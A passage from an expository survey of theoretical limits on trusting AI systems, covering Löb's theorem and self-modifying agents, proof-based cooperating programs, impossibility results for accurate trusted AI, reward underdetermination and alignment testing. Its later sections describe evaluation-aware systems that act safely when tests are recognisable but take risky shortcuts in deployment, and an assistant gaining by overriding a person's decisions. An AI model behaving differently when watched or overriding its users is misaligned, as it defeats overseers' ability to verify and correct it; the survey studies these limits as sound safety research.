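
### Escapes and their costs

One workaround is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system be the previous one plus the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. But an agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor, and each generation can prove less than the one before it, although self-modification was meant to improve the agent. If the first agent uses a system that contains all of these, it doesn't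 have to choose a number, but its successor does, and the countdown starts from there. Researchers have also built constructions that avoid the countdown, which *Paradoxes of rational agency* calls clever but with "a nonstandard flavor".

Another way to avoid Löb's theorem is to change the logic of belief so that one line of the theorem's proof fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives up the introspection used at line 4. An agent that believes φ must not rule out that it knows φ, but it doesn't have to believe that it knows φ. Requiring that further belief would bring back introspection and Löb's theorem, and the paper argues that a realistic agent should reject the requirement anyway, out of epistemic modesty. This is reasonable for beliefs, but it doesn't help an agent whose standard is proof in a system like T, because introspection is then a fact about T that changing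 the rules for belief can't remove.

Self-trust is less restricted for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that an agent can consistently assign probabilities to all sentences, including sentences about those probabilities, and be almost exactly right about what they are. If its probability for a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

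A sentence λ equivalent to "the agent's probability for λ is below 1" shows what "almost" means. If the probability were below 1, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of λ, which would make the probability 1. So the probability must be 1. Because λ is equivalent to the claim that its probability is below 1, the agent is also certain of that false claim. But it is equally certain that the probability is above 0.999, and above every other number less than 1, so its error about its own probability is smaller than any positive number. No real computer could run such an agent, and Demski and colleagues note that the scheme isn't computationally feasible.

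Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015, also rely on probability. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can ask whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The given program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. A program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than ½, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. The oracle may answer at random in that case, so there is no contradiction.

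The diagonal argument needed a function with no fixed point, such as the one that swaps 0 and 1. The corresponding function on probabilities, which takes p to 1 − p, has a fixed point at ½. Any function on probabilities without a fixed point must jump somewhere, and the oracle's random answers smooth out the jumps. Agents with a reflective oracle can therefore reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, as game theory usually assumes, but no program can replace the oracle.

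Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can in principle run on an ordinary computer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them like prices in a betting market. Under the traditional test, an agent's probabilities are rational if no bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. As Demski and colleagues explain, this test assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent, which makes little sense if one of them has computed for longer. Logical induction instead requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from the agent while risking a limited sum.

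An agent of this kind comes to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. If the axioms are consistent, it also becomes nearly certain that no proof shorter than some length reaches a contradiction, and it can keep raising that length. Both results are compatible with Gödel's theorem because the agent grows confident that the axioms are consistent without proving it. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Demski and colleagues add that the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything.

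### Approving successors without proof

An agent with trustworthy beliefs may still have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Under most standard decision theories, the agent should refuse once the coin has landed heads, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45 on average. An agent that would refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays.

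Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. An updateless agent pays without having to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove two main results about such agents. In the simpler one, the agent chooses a complete policy, covering every possible observation, in a single calculation. They assume the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its results. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

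They find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything at once and never has to trust a later decision. In their more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, without remembering the first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it treats the two choices as independent and thinks the chance of green on the other occasion is below one third, it presses red.

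The second theorem needs several further assumptions to rule out such failures. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also expect its future choice to turn out at least as well as if it could work out the best choice now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle. The theorem also requires the agent to calculate expected values of its own expected values, which brings back the problem of self-reference. Demski and colleagues suggest handling this within Christiano's framework but haven't done so.

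*Understanding Trust* therefore avoids Löb's theorem, but it assumes much of the self-trust that a tiling result should explain. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about future choices. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks better to it by more than ε. To eliminate this margin, the agent has to learn to make ε shrink towards zero for all possible modifications together, and the result doesn't guarantee that it will.

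Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returns to agents that rely on proof. Payor proposes that the first agent prove only that proofs of its successor's safety will exist, rather than prove that the successor's actions will be safe. Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because an agent that accepts "provably safe" never needs to derive "safe" from it. The people who use the agent still have to infer safety from provable safety, by assuming that the proof system is sound. They would have had to assume this about the first agent anyway, so the approach seems to add little to what they must assume, at least in the basic setting Payor considers.

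### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy with one extra space in the code. A program that instead runs its opponent to see what it does will never finish if the opponent does the same. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied a program they call FairBot, which searches for a proof in T that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

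When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. From the code, T proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If T proves "A and B", it proves each separately, so □B and □A hold, and these imply A and B. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B". Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

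The same mathematics produces the Löbian obstacle, where the agent would need the premise of Löb's theorem without its conclusion, which the theorem rules out. In this case the designers want the conclusion, and the programs' code makes the premise true. If T is sound, FairBot also cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will.

The theorem can also lead to mutual defection, even between programs that sound more generous than FairBot. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If it meets a copy of itself, the same argument applies with "defects" in place of "cooperates", and both programs defect.

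FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and a second proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof can use T plus the axiom that T is consistent. PrudentBot needs this extra axiom to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, and T alone can't prove that no such proof exists.

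These programs may search for proofs forever, which real programs can't do. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so programs can cooperate in the same way if the length limit is large enough. Critch emphasizes that this form of cooperation is much more robust than requiring identical code, because it doesn't depend on how the opponent is written.

### Accurate, trusted and at human level

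Panigrahy and Sharan consider AI systems that receive a problem and either answer it or say "don't know". A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. A group of people trusts the system if every member assumes that it is accurate, based on theory or testing. The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties at once.

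The main task in their proof is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it finishes on every input. If an AI system A for this task always finishes and involves no randomness, a short program called Gödel_program is enough as a witness. It runs A on Gödel_program's own code, loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise returns 0. An accurate A can't answer "well-behaved", because Gödel_program would then loop forever. Gödel_program therefore returns 0, so it is well-behaved. People who trust A can follow this argument to conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved, which A can't do.

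A more elaborate version covers systems that are random or may never finish. Instead of running A, this Gödel_program takes as input a program P and a purported step-by-step record of A's work on P. If the record is valid and ends with "well-behaved", it runs P with P's own code and the record as input, then adds "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise, it returns 0.

Checking a record takes finite time. If A is accurate, any program with a valid record that ends in "well-behaved" finishes, so Gödel_program finishes too. Suppose A called Gödel_program itself well-behaved, and Gödel_program received its own code and the record of that verdict as input. Its output would have to equal "Not" followed by the same output, which is impossible for a finite string. Adding "Not" plays the role of the function without a fixed point. Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for any A, but it requires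 A to be accurate. An inaccurate A can call Gödel_program well-behaved, and Gödel_program then calls itself forever and has no output.

The result extends to planning problems and to other semantic properties of programs, such as never entering a harmful state. It also has a version for finite problems, which works like the earlier argument about checkers with a time limit. To decide whether a certain program halts within N steps, an accurate A has to spend almost N steps or answer "don't know". Yet anyone who assumes that A is accurate has a short proof that the program doesn't halt within N steps.

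Their last theorem replaces accuracy with a form of calibration. If A answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's own chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and the same goes for "does not halt". The new witness runs A on the witness's own code many times to estimate whether p is above ½. It loops forever if p seems to be above ½ and halts if p seems to be below ½. If p is above ½, the witness halts with probability at most 0.01, which is too low for A to be calibrated. If p is below ½ but not zero, the witness halts with probability at least 0.99, which is too high. If p is exactly ½, the estimate rarely settles, and the witness halts with probability at most 0.1, which is also too low. Only p = 0 remains, so a calibrated A never answers "halts" for the witness, even though the witness nearly always halts.

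Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always answer "don't know". Their proof doesn't establish this, because their definition still allows A to answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. The gap matters little, since A never gives the right answer in either case.

The definition of calibration is a bigger problem. Calibration is normally measured over many cases, so one strange program hardly affects it, but Panigrahy and Sharan require it for each program separately. Their condition is also not strictly weaker than accuracy, although they intend it to be. Suppose a system is given a program that always halts, and it answers "halts" half the time and "don't know" the other half. The system is accurate because it never makes a false claim, but it isn't calibrated because it answers "halts" with probability ½, which is too far from the program's halting probability of 1. The theorem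 therefore doesn't show that a forecaster calibrated in the usual sense would fail.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) first stated the main theorem in more alarming terms, using "safe" for a system that makes no false claims and "AGI" for one that matches people on every problem. The revision changed these terms to "accurate" and "human-level reasoning" but kept the central proof, which suggests the proof never depended on the ordinary meaning of "safe". A system that answers every question truthfully could still be unsafe in the ordinary sense, for example by helping someone build a weapon. The revision also defines trust relative to a particular group of people rather than by what is scientifically accepted, which makes it easier to see who is making each assumption.

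### What the people assume

The argument about Gödel_program proves that if A is accurate, then Gödel_program is well-behaved. A system that can reason about programs could prove this too. People conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved because they also assume that A is accurate. If A made the same assumption and answered "well-behaved", Gödel_program would loop forever and the answer would be wrong. Gödel and Löb found the same limit, with T's soundness in place of A's accuracy.

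Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition of human-level reasoning with an analogy to chess. If most players could easily solve a position that defeated an AI system, we would hesitate to say that the system reasons at human level. But a chess player and a computer work from the same position and rules, while in the theorem the people start with a premise that A can't safely use. If we compare what A and the people can prove from the same premises, Gödel_program no longer separates them.

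A program of a few lines could replace the people. It could take "A is accurate" as an axiom, derive that Gödel_program is well-behaved and print the answer. It would do better than A on this problem, though it would be useless for any other.

The construction also applies to a person. Suppose that Alice always eventually answers questions about programs and is never wrong. Alice_program asks her whether Alice_program is well-behaved, loops forever if she says yes, and stops otherwise. Yes would be wrong because the program would then loop, and no would be wrong because it would then stop, so she has to say "don't know". Her friend Bob, who assumes that she is accurate, can see that the program will stop, and so can an AI system that makes the same assumption. Alice may well work this out herself, but if she told the program so, it would loop and she would be wrong. The more elaborate proof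 doesn't apply as neatly to a person, because nobody can write down a complete record of Alice's thinking and check it step by step.

So the protection comes from standing outside the system in question, not from being human. Bob also has a program of his own that he can't judge. If Alice and Bob both reasoned by fixed formal rules, the argument about two systems with axioms asserting each other's accuracy would apply to them too, so they couldn't each adopt such an axiom about the other.

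Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate that A's developers could try to repair it by training a new version, A′, to answer correctly about Gödel_program. They reply that someone could then write a new Gödel_program for A′. This reply is correct, but it applies to the people as well. To solve the new problem, they have to assume that A′ is accurate, which doesn't follow from the accuracy of A, and they need another such assumption for each later version.

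In practice, trust in A would rest on evidence. Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly allow this and note that people can trust a system that is in fact inaccurate. An engineer who has tested A on a million programs may reasonably conclude that Gödel_program will stop, but her conclusion is only as certain as her tests. The theorem requires A to make no errors, yet it allows the engineer to use a well-supported guess as a premise in a proof.

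Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that programs that call an AI system on themselves may not be far-fetched once such systems are in general use. Even so, a system loses little if it can't certify one program written to contradict it. It is more serious that the system can't certify its own accuracy, because someone else then has to.

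### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds aren't machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose made a similar case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). They reasoned that any consistent machine that supposedly matches a human mathematician has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove but the mathematician can see is true, so the machine doesn't match the mathematician.

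However, the mathematician can see that the sentence is true only if she knows that the machine is consistent. If the machine really does match her, she must know that her own reasoning is consistent, and people can't be certain of that. Panigrahy and Sharan call this a core objection and trace replies to such arguments back to Turing. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert that very sentence, though everyone else can see that it is true.

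In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. His theorem doesn't determine which.

Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly distance their theorem from the Lucas–Penrose argument. Lucas and Penrose need people to know that the machine is consistent, while Panigrahy and Sharan assume this in their theorem and call the assumption trust. The assumption makes their proof valid where the older argument has a gap, but it also means the theorem can't support the older argument's conclusion, because a machine that trusted A would do just as well as a person.

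## Inferring goals and alignment from behaviour

People usually decide whether to trust an AI system by watching what it does, not by proving theorems about it. Some researchers also hope that AI systems will learn what people want by watching what they do. In both cases, the observer infers a hidden fact from behaviour, which can fail because two hidden facts may produce exactly the same behaviour. Proofs that use this follow the underdetermination pattern. They involve no self-reference and apply even to an observer with unlimited computing power.

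### Identifiability

Suppose that each hypothesis θ about a hidden fact predicts a probability distribution P_θ over the evidence we could collect. The hidden fact is identifiable if different hypotheses always predict different distributions. If two hypotheses predict the same distribution, no amount of evidence of that kind can favour one over the other.

For example, suppose a scale shows that two suitcases together weigh 30 kg. Only their total weight is identifiable, because they could weigh 10 and 20 kg or 15 kg each, and repeating the measurement would not show which.

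An underdetermination proof needs a witness of this kind, a pair of hypotheses that fit the same evidence but give different answers. The suitcases also show the main ways to avoid underdetermination. We could assume that the suitcases weigh the same, or weigh one of them alone. And if the airline charges by total weight, we don't need to know the individual weights.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

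Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. In the standard model, an agent moves between states by taking actions and tries to maximize its total reward. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. Even if we assume that a careful driver is acting optimally, watching them drive can't rule out that they are indifferent between arriving and crashing. Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which the observed policy does much better than its alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but only because the researchers chose that preference, not because of evidence.

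Many less trivial rewards also fit the same behaviour. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot cleans a house where the hall has potential 10 and every other room has potential 0. Entering the hall adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the robot's reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. If the robot instead stays in the hall forever, it loses 1 on every later step, and these losses also total 9 after discounting.

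On every route, each potential is added once and subtracted once, except the starting state's, which is only subtracted, so the total reward always changes by −Φ(s₀). In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. An observer therefore can't tell from a perfect planner's behaviour whether its reward is R or R′.

### Separating wants from mistakes

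People plan imperfectly, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they fall short of getting it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model this with a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing.

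Consider Ben, who faces only two situations:

| Situation | What Ben does | Reward R | Reward −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the supermarket | Buys fruit | Fruit 1, pizza 0 | Fruit −1, pizza 0 |
| At home, tired | Orders pizza | Fruit 0, pizza 1 | Fruit 0, pizza −1 |

A rational planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, produces exactly this behaviour from R. An anti-rational planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, produces the same behaviour from −R. An indifferent planner ignores the reward and always returns Ben's policy, so it fits any reward, including zero. Most people who know Ben would instead say that he wants to eat fruit in both situations but gives in when he is tired.

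All four explanations predict the same behaviour, but depending on which one it accepts, a helpful assistant might order the pizza sooner, steer Ben away from everything he chooses, do nothing, or hide the menu.

Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. From any pair that fits, a short program recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, another short program builds each of the three degenerate pairs. So for every pair (p, R) that fits,

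K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest of all. Simplicity also can't distinguish a correct pair from its exact opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes only a few symbols.

The constants depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair takes a single symbol and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a "reasonable" language have short expressions for a few basic operations, such as negation and picking the action with the highest reward. This condition is mild because ordinary programming languages meet it.

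They also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against the correct pair. They give arguments for this but no proof. One is that a full account of someone's biases contains many numbers. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

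The conjecture is less secure than the rest of the argument. The shortest program for Ben's behaviour might well represent what he wants and then apply his weaknesses. The indifferent planner would contain this whole program, with all of it labelled "planner". Choosing the simplest program could then give us the right mechanism without showing which part of it represents what Ben wants.

An assistant that doesn't know the right reward can't rely on a cautious policy either. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result. Suppose that under a reward R the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0, and that the assistant's policy earns 6. If R is correct, its regret is 4. If −R is correct, the best policy earns 0 and the assistant earns −6, so its regret is 6. The two regrets add up to 10 whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann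 take the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for every policy, some reward makes the regret at least half its maximum possible value.

### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

This matters to an assistant that is supposed to do better than Ben would on his own. Someone who only wants to predict or imitate Ben can ignore it, because every pair that fits gives the same prediction.

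Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let f(R) be the evidence that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be what we want to compute from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Potential shaping passes the test if we want an optimal policy, because it never changes which policies are optimal. The zero reward passes only with a further assumption about the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues consider a demonstrator who takes each optimal action with positive probability. Every action is optimal under the zero reward, so a driver of this kind with that reward would sometimes crash. If the driver is always careful, we can therefore rule out the zero reward.

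They then work out exactly what various kinds of evidence leave undetermined. An imperfect demonstrator can reveal more than a perfect one. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human error, assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If they do, the frequency of each mistake shows how much they care about avoiding it, whereas a perfect demonstrator reveals only which actions are best.

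The same is true when people choose the better of two pieces of behaviour. If someone picks A over B 51 per cent of the time, the two are nearly equal in value, and if she picks A 99 per cent of the time, A is much better. Someone who never errs reveals only the order of her preferences. From the order A, B, C, we can't tell whether she would rather have B for certain or toss a coin between A and C, so perfectly reliable comparisons aren't enough when the results of actions are uncertain.

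Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. Suppose that in training a button sends a robot to the left or the right room with equal probability. The true reward is 0 in both rooms, but the robot learns a reward of 100 for the left room and −100 for the right. Pressing the button is worth 0 on average under either reward, so no demonstration in this environment can correct the error. If the button in the real building sends the robot left 90 per cent of the time, pressing it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 under the learned reward, and the robot will press the button when it should be indifferent.

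Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Wherever the effects of actions differ between training and deployment, we can choose any average values for those actions and find a reward that produces them while fitting all the training evidence. The proof requires rewards to depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears. Evidence from several environments can also reduce it.

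These results take the planner as given. Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the reward produces the data, but they acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If the planner is unknown, R and −R both fit the data, and the best policy for one is the worst for the other, so the ambiguity fails the test badly.

### Systems that can recognize a test

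Someone who tests an AI system also has to infer something hidden from a sample of behaviour. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats alignment as a hypothesis about how a system behaves in every possible interaction. Any test suite covers only a finite number of interactions, and two hypotheses may agree on all of those but differ on others.

Some systems also behave differently when there are signs of a test, such as an unusual style of question. Santos-Grueiro calls them evaluation-aware, although they don't need any concept of a test. In his toy example, agents have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails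 and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. All three pass the tests, so the results can't distinguish the reliable agent from the other two. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that behaviour can depend on signs of evaluation in practice.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem adds little to its assumptions. It assumes that two hypotheses agree on every tested interaction and diverge on others, and it concludes that the tests can't distinguish them. The proof doesn't rely on evaluation awareness, because the hypotheses could diverge on any untested input. He presents the theorem as conditional and illustrative.

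Evaluation awareness matters because it undermines the usual remedy of running more tests. If a system reacts to the style of the tests, another thousand in the same style reveal nothing about how it behaves without that style. Santos-Grueiro bounds the size of this effect by

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between testing and real use. I measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in testing or real use, and ranges from 0 to about 0.69, where the system can always tell. If I is 0.005, the probability of any kind of action can be at most 10 percentage points higher in real use than in testing.

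That is not very reassuring if the action is a rare disaster. This formula limits the difference to a tenth of a percentage point only if I is at most 0.0000005, less than a millionth of its maximum. The system's observations include the questions, so the tests would have to look almost exactly like real use.

### Two classifiers and a query at 0.05

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) proves two theorems about procedures that label systems "aligned" or "unaligned". A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal concludes that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

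According to one theorem, a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For a standard type of neural network, this depends on the widely believed conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. According to the other theorem, a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will match an aligned one on all of them.

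Agarwal illustrates both with a family of simple classifiers. Each takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The classifier with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 isn't. They differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart.

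A tester who knows the definition of "aligned" would try x = 0.05. The classifier with θ = 0.04 outputs 1, and the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. With this single query, the tester would judge every classifier in the family correctly except the one with θ = 0.05, which is aligned but outputs 0. If the definition required an output of 1 on *more than* 95 per cent of inputs, this one query would be sound, complete and tractable.

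Agarwal also gives a lower bound on the share of classifiers that a tester must wrongly reject. Any n queries leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide between neighbouring queries. Agarwal places the boundary between aligned and unaligned in the middle of this gap, so a sound tester must reject aligned classifiers whose thresholds span at least half the gap. This requires choosing the boundary after the tester has chosen the queries, whereas in the example the boundary is 0.05 from the start and the tester can use it. A tester with access to the code can read the value of θ without making any queries.

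The impossibility therefore rests on Agarwal's separate Assumption 2, that for every finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them but have different alignment scores. This is too weak for the proof, which needs one aligned system and one misaligned system. For example, classifiers with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02 agree at x = 0.05 and have different scores, but both are aligned. If we assume that an aligned and a misaligned system agree on every test set, the theorem follows in a few lines for any procedure that uses only outputs, but the assumption then contains nearly all of the conclusion.

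The corrected assumption is plausible for large language models and any test set that people could run. The possible inputs vastly outnumber the tests, and some networks of a given size probably pass every test and misbehave on other inputs. This doesn't mean that training is likely to produce one.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A method that calculates guaranteed limits on the output without trying individual inputs confirmed this for regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but was inconclusive for those covering 64 per cent or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

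Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem about finite tests, but the method uses the network's weights and doesn't rely on tests. Its limits are known to be loose. The network was also correct at only 95 per cent of the points on a grid, so it may not have the required property. One of the slower exact methods Agarwal describes could probably determine whether a network this small has it.

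### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible want or a mistake. For Ben, we might assume that people choose worse when they are tired, or that what he says he wants on a calm morning is a good guide to his goals. Behaviour alone can't confirm such assumptions, because the degenerate explanations fit any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what is can't by themselves imply what ought to be.

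People often agree about what someone wants and which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share many normative assumptions, and they hope that a machine given a few of these could infer the rest from data. This seems reasonable, since the theorem excludes only inference without such assumptions. The theorem gives no reason to think that the necessary assumptions are hard to write down, although the complexity of human biases suggests that some may be.

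A wrong assumption can be worse than none, because it makes an AI system confident in a mistake. If Ben has pizza every evening he is tired, an assistant that assumes his errors are random will conclude that he strongly likes pizza. Similarly, a system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they love the product.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an assistant with the right reward function for a person can gain by overriding her decisions, if she is not fully rational and the assistant cares only about satisfying that function. Their model has no term for self-determination, so a designer would have to add one.

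### Random tests

Agarwal's theorem about tests depends on someone choosing the misaligned system to suit the tests. A tester can make this harder by choosing the tests at random. If the tester picks inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a 2 per cent chance of falling between 0.04 and 0.06. With 149 random inputs, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls in that range and separates the two classifiers, even if the tester doesn't know where they differ.

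More generally, a system that fails on a share ε of all cases passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)^n. If a system passes 299 tests in a row, we can reject the hypothesis that it fails at least 1 per cent of the time, at the 5 per cent significance level. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at the same level takes about three million tests. Some misaligned systems would still pass, but most of them would have low failure rates.

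Agarwal recognizes this escape, which accepts a small probability of error instead of requiring strict soundness, and describes current evaluations of AI systems as a form of it. But it requires two conditions that are hard to meet. The tester must be able to recognize a failure, though in practice evaluators use substitutes for alignment, such as scores from a model trained on human ratings. The tests must also come from the same distribution as real use, and a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

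One way to meet the condition about distribution is to check a random sample of real interactions. Nothing distinguishes the sampled interactions from the others when they happen, so the system has no sign of a check to react to. But the system is already in use by then. For actions that could do serious harm, someone would have to hold back each action until the check is complete, or accept the risk.

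### Looking inside the system

Evidence about how a system works internally could separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. He has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

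If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code would show which version she is only if the variables mean what their names suggest. The parts of a brain or a neural network have no names, so someone has to work out what they represent.

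*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much recordings of a network's internal units can add to input–output tests. It compares two small networks built to have identical inputs and outputs at a given delay. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other, the signal passes along a chain. No number of input–output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after 17 trials. But if one unit remains unrecorded, single-step recordings can leave other properties of a network undetermined, however often they are repeated. With several unrecorded units, longer recordings can also leave such properties undetermined.

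They also calculate how many experiments a claim about a mechanism requires. Let D* be the average information per experiment that separates the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. A procedure that is sure to confirm the claim eventually, with an error probability of at most α, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

experiments. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300. If D* is 0, no number of experiments is enough, which is the case that an underdetermination proof describes.

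### Several explanations of one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, and then try to identify the algorithm it implements. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these 85 circuits had, on average, about 536 possible interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

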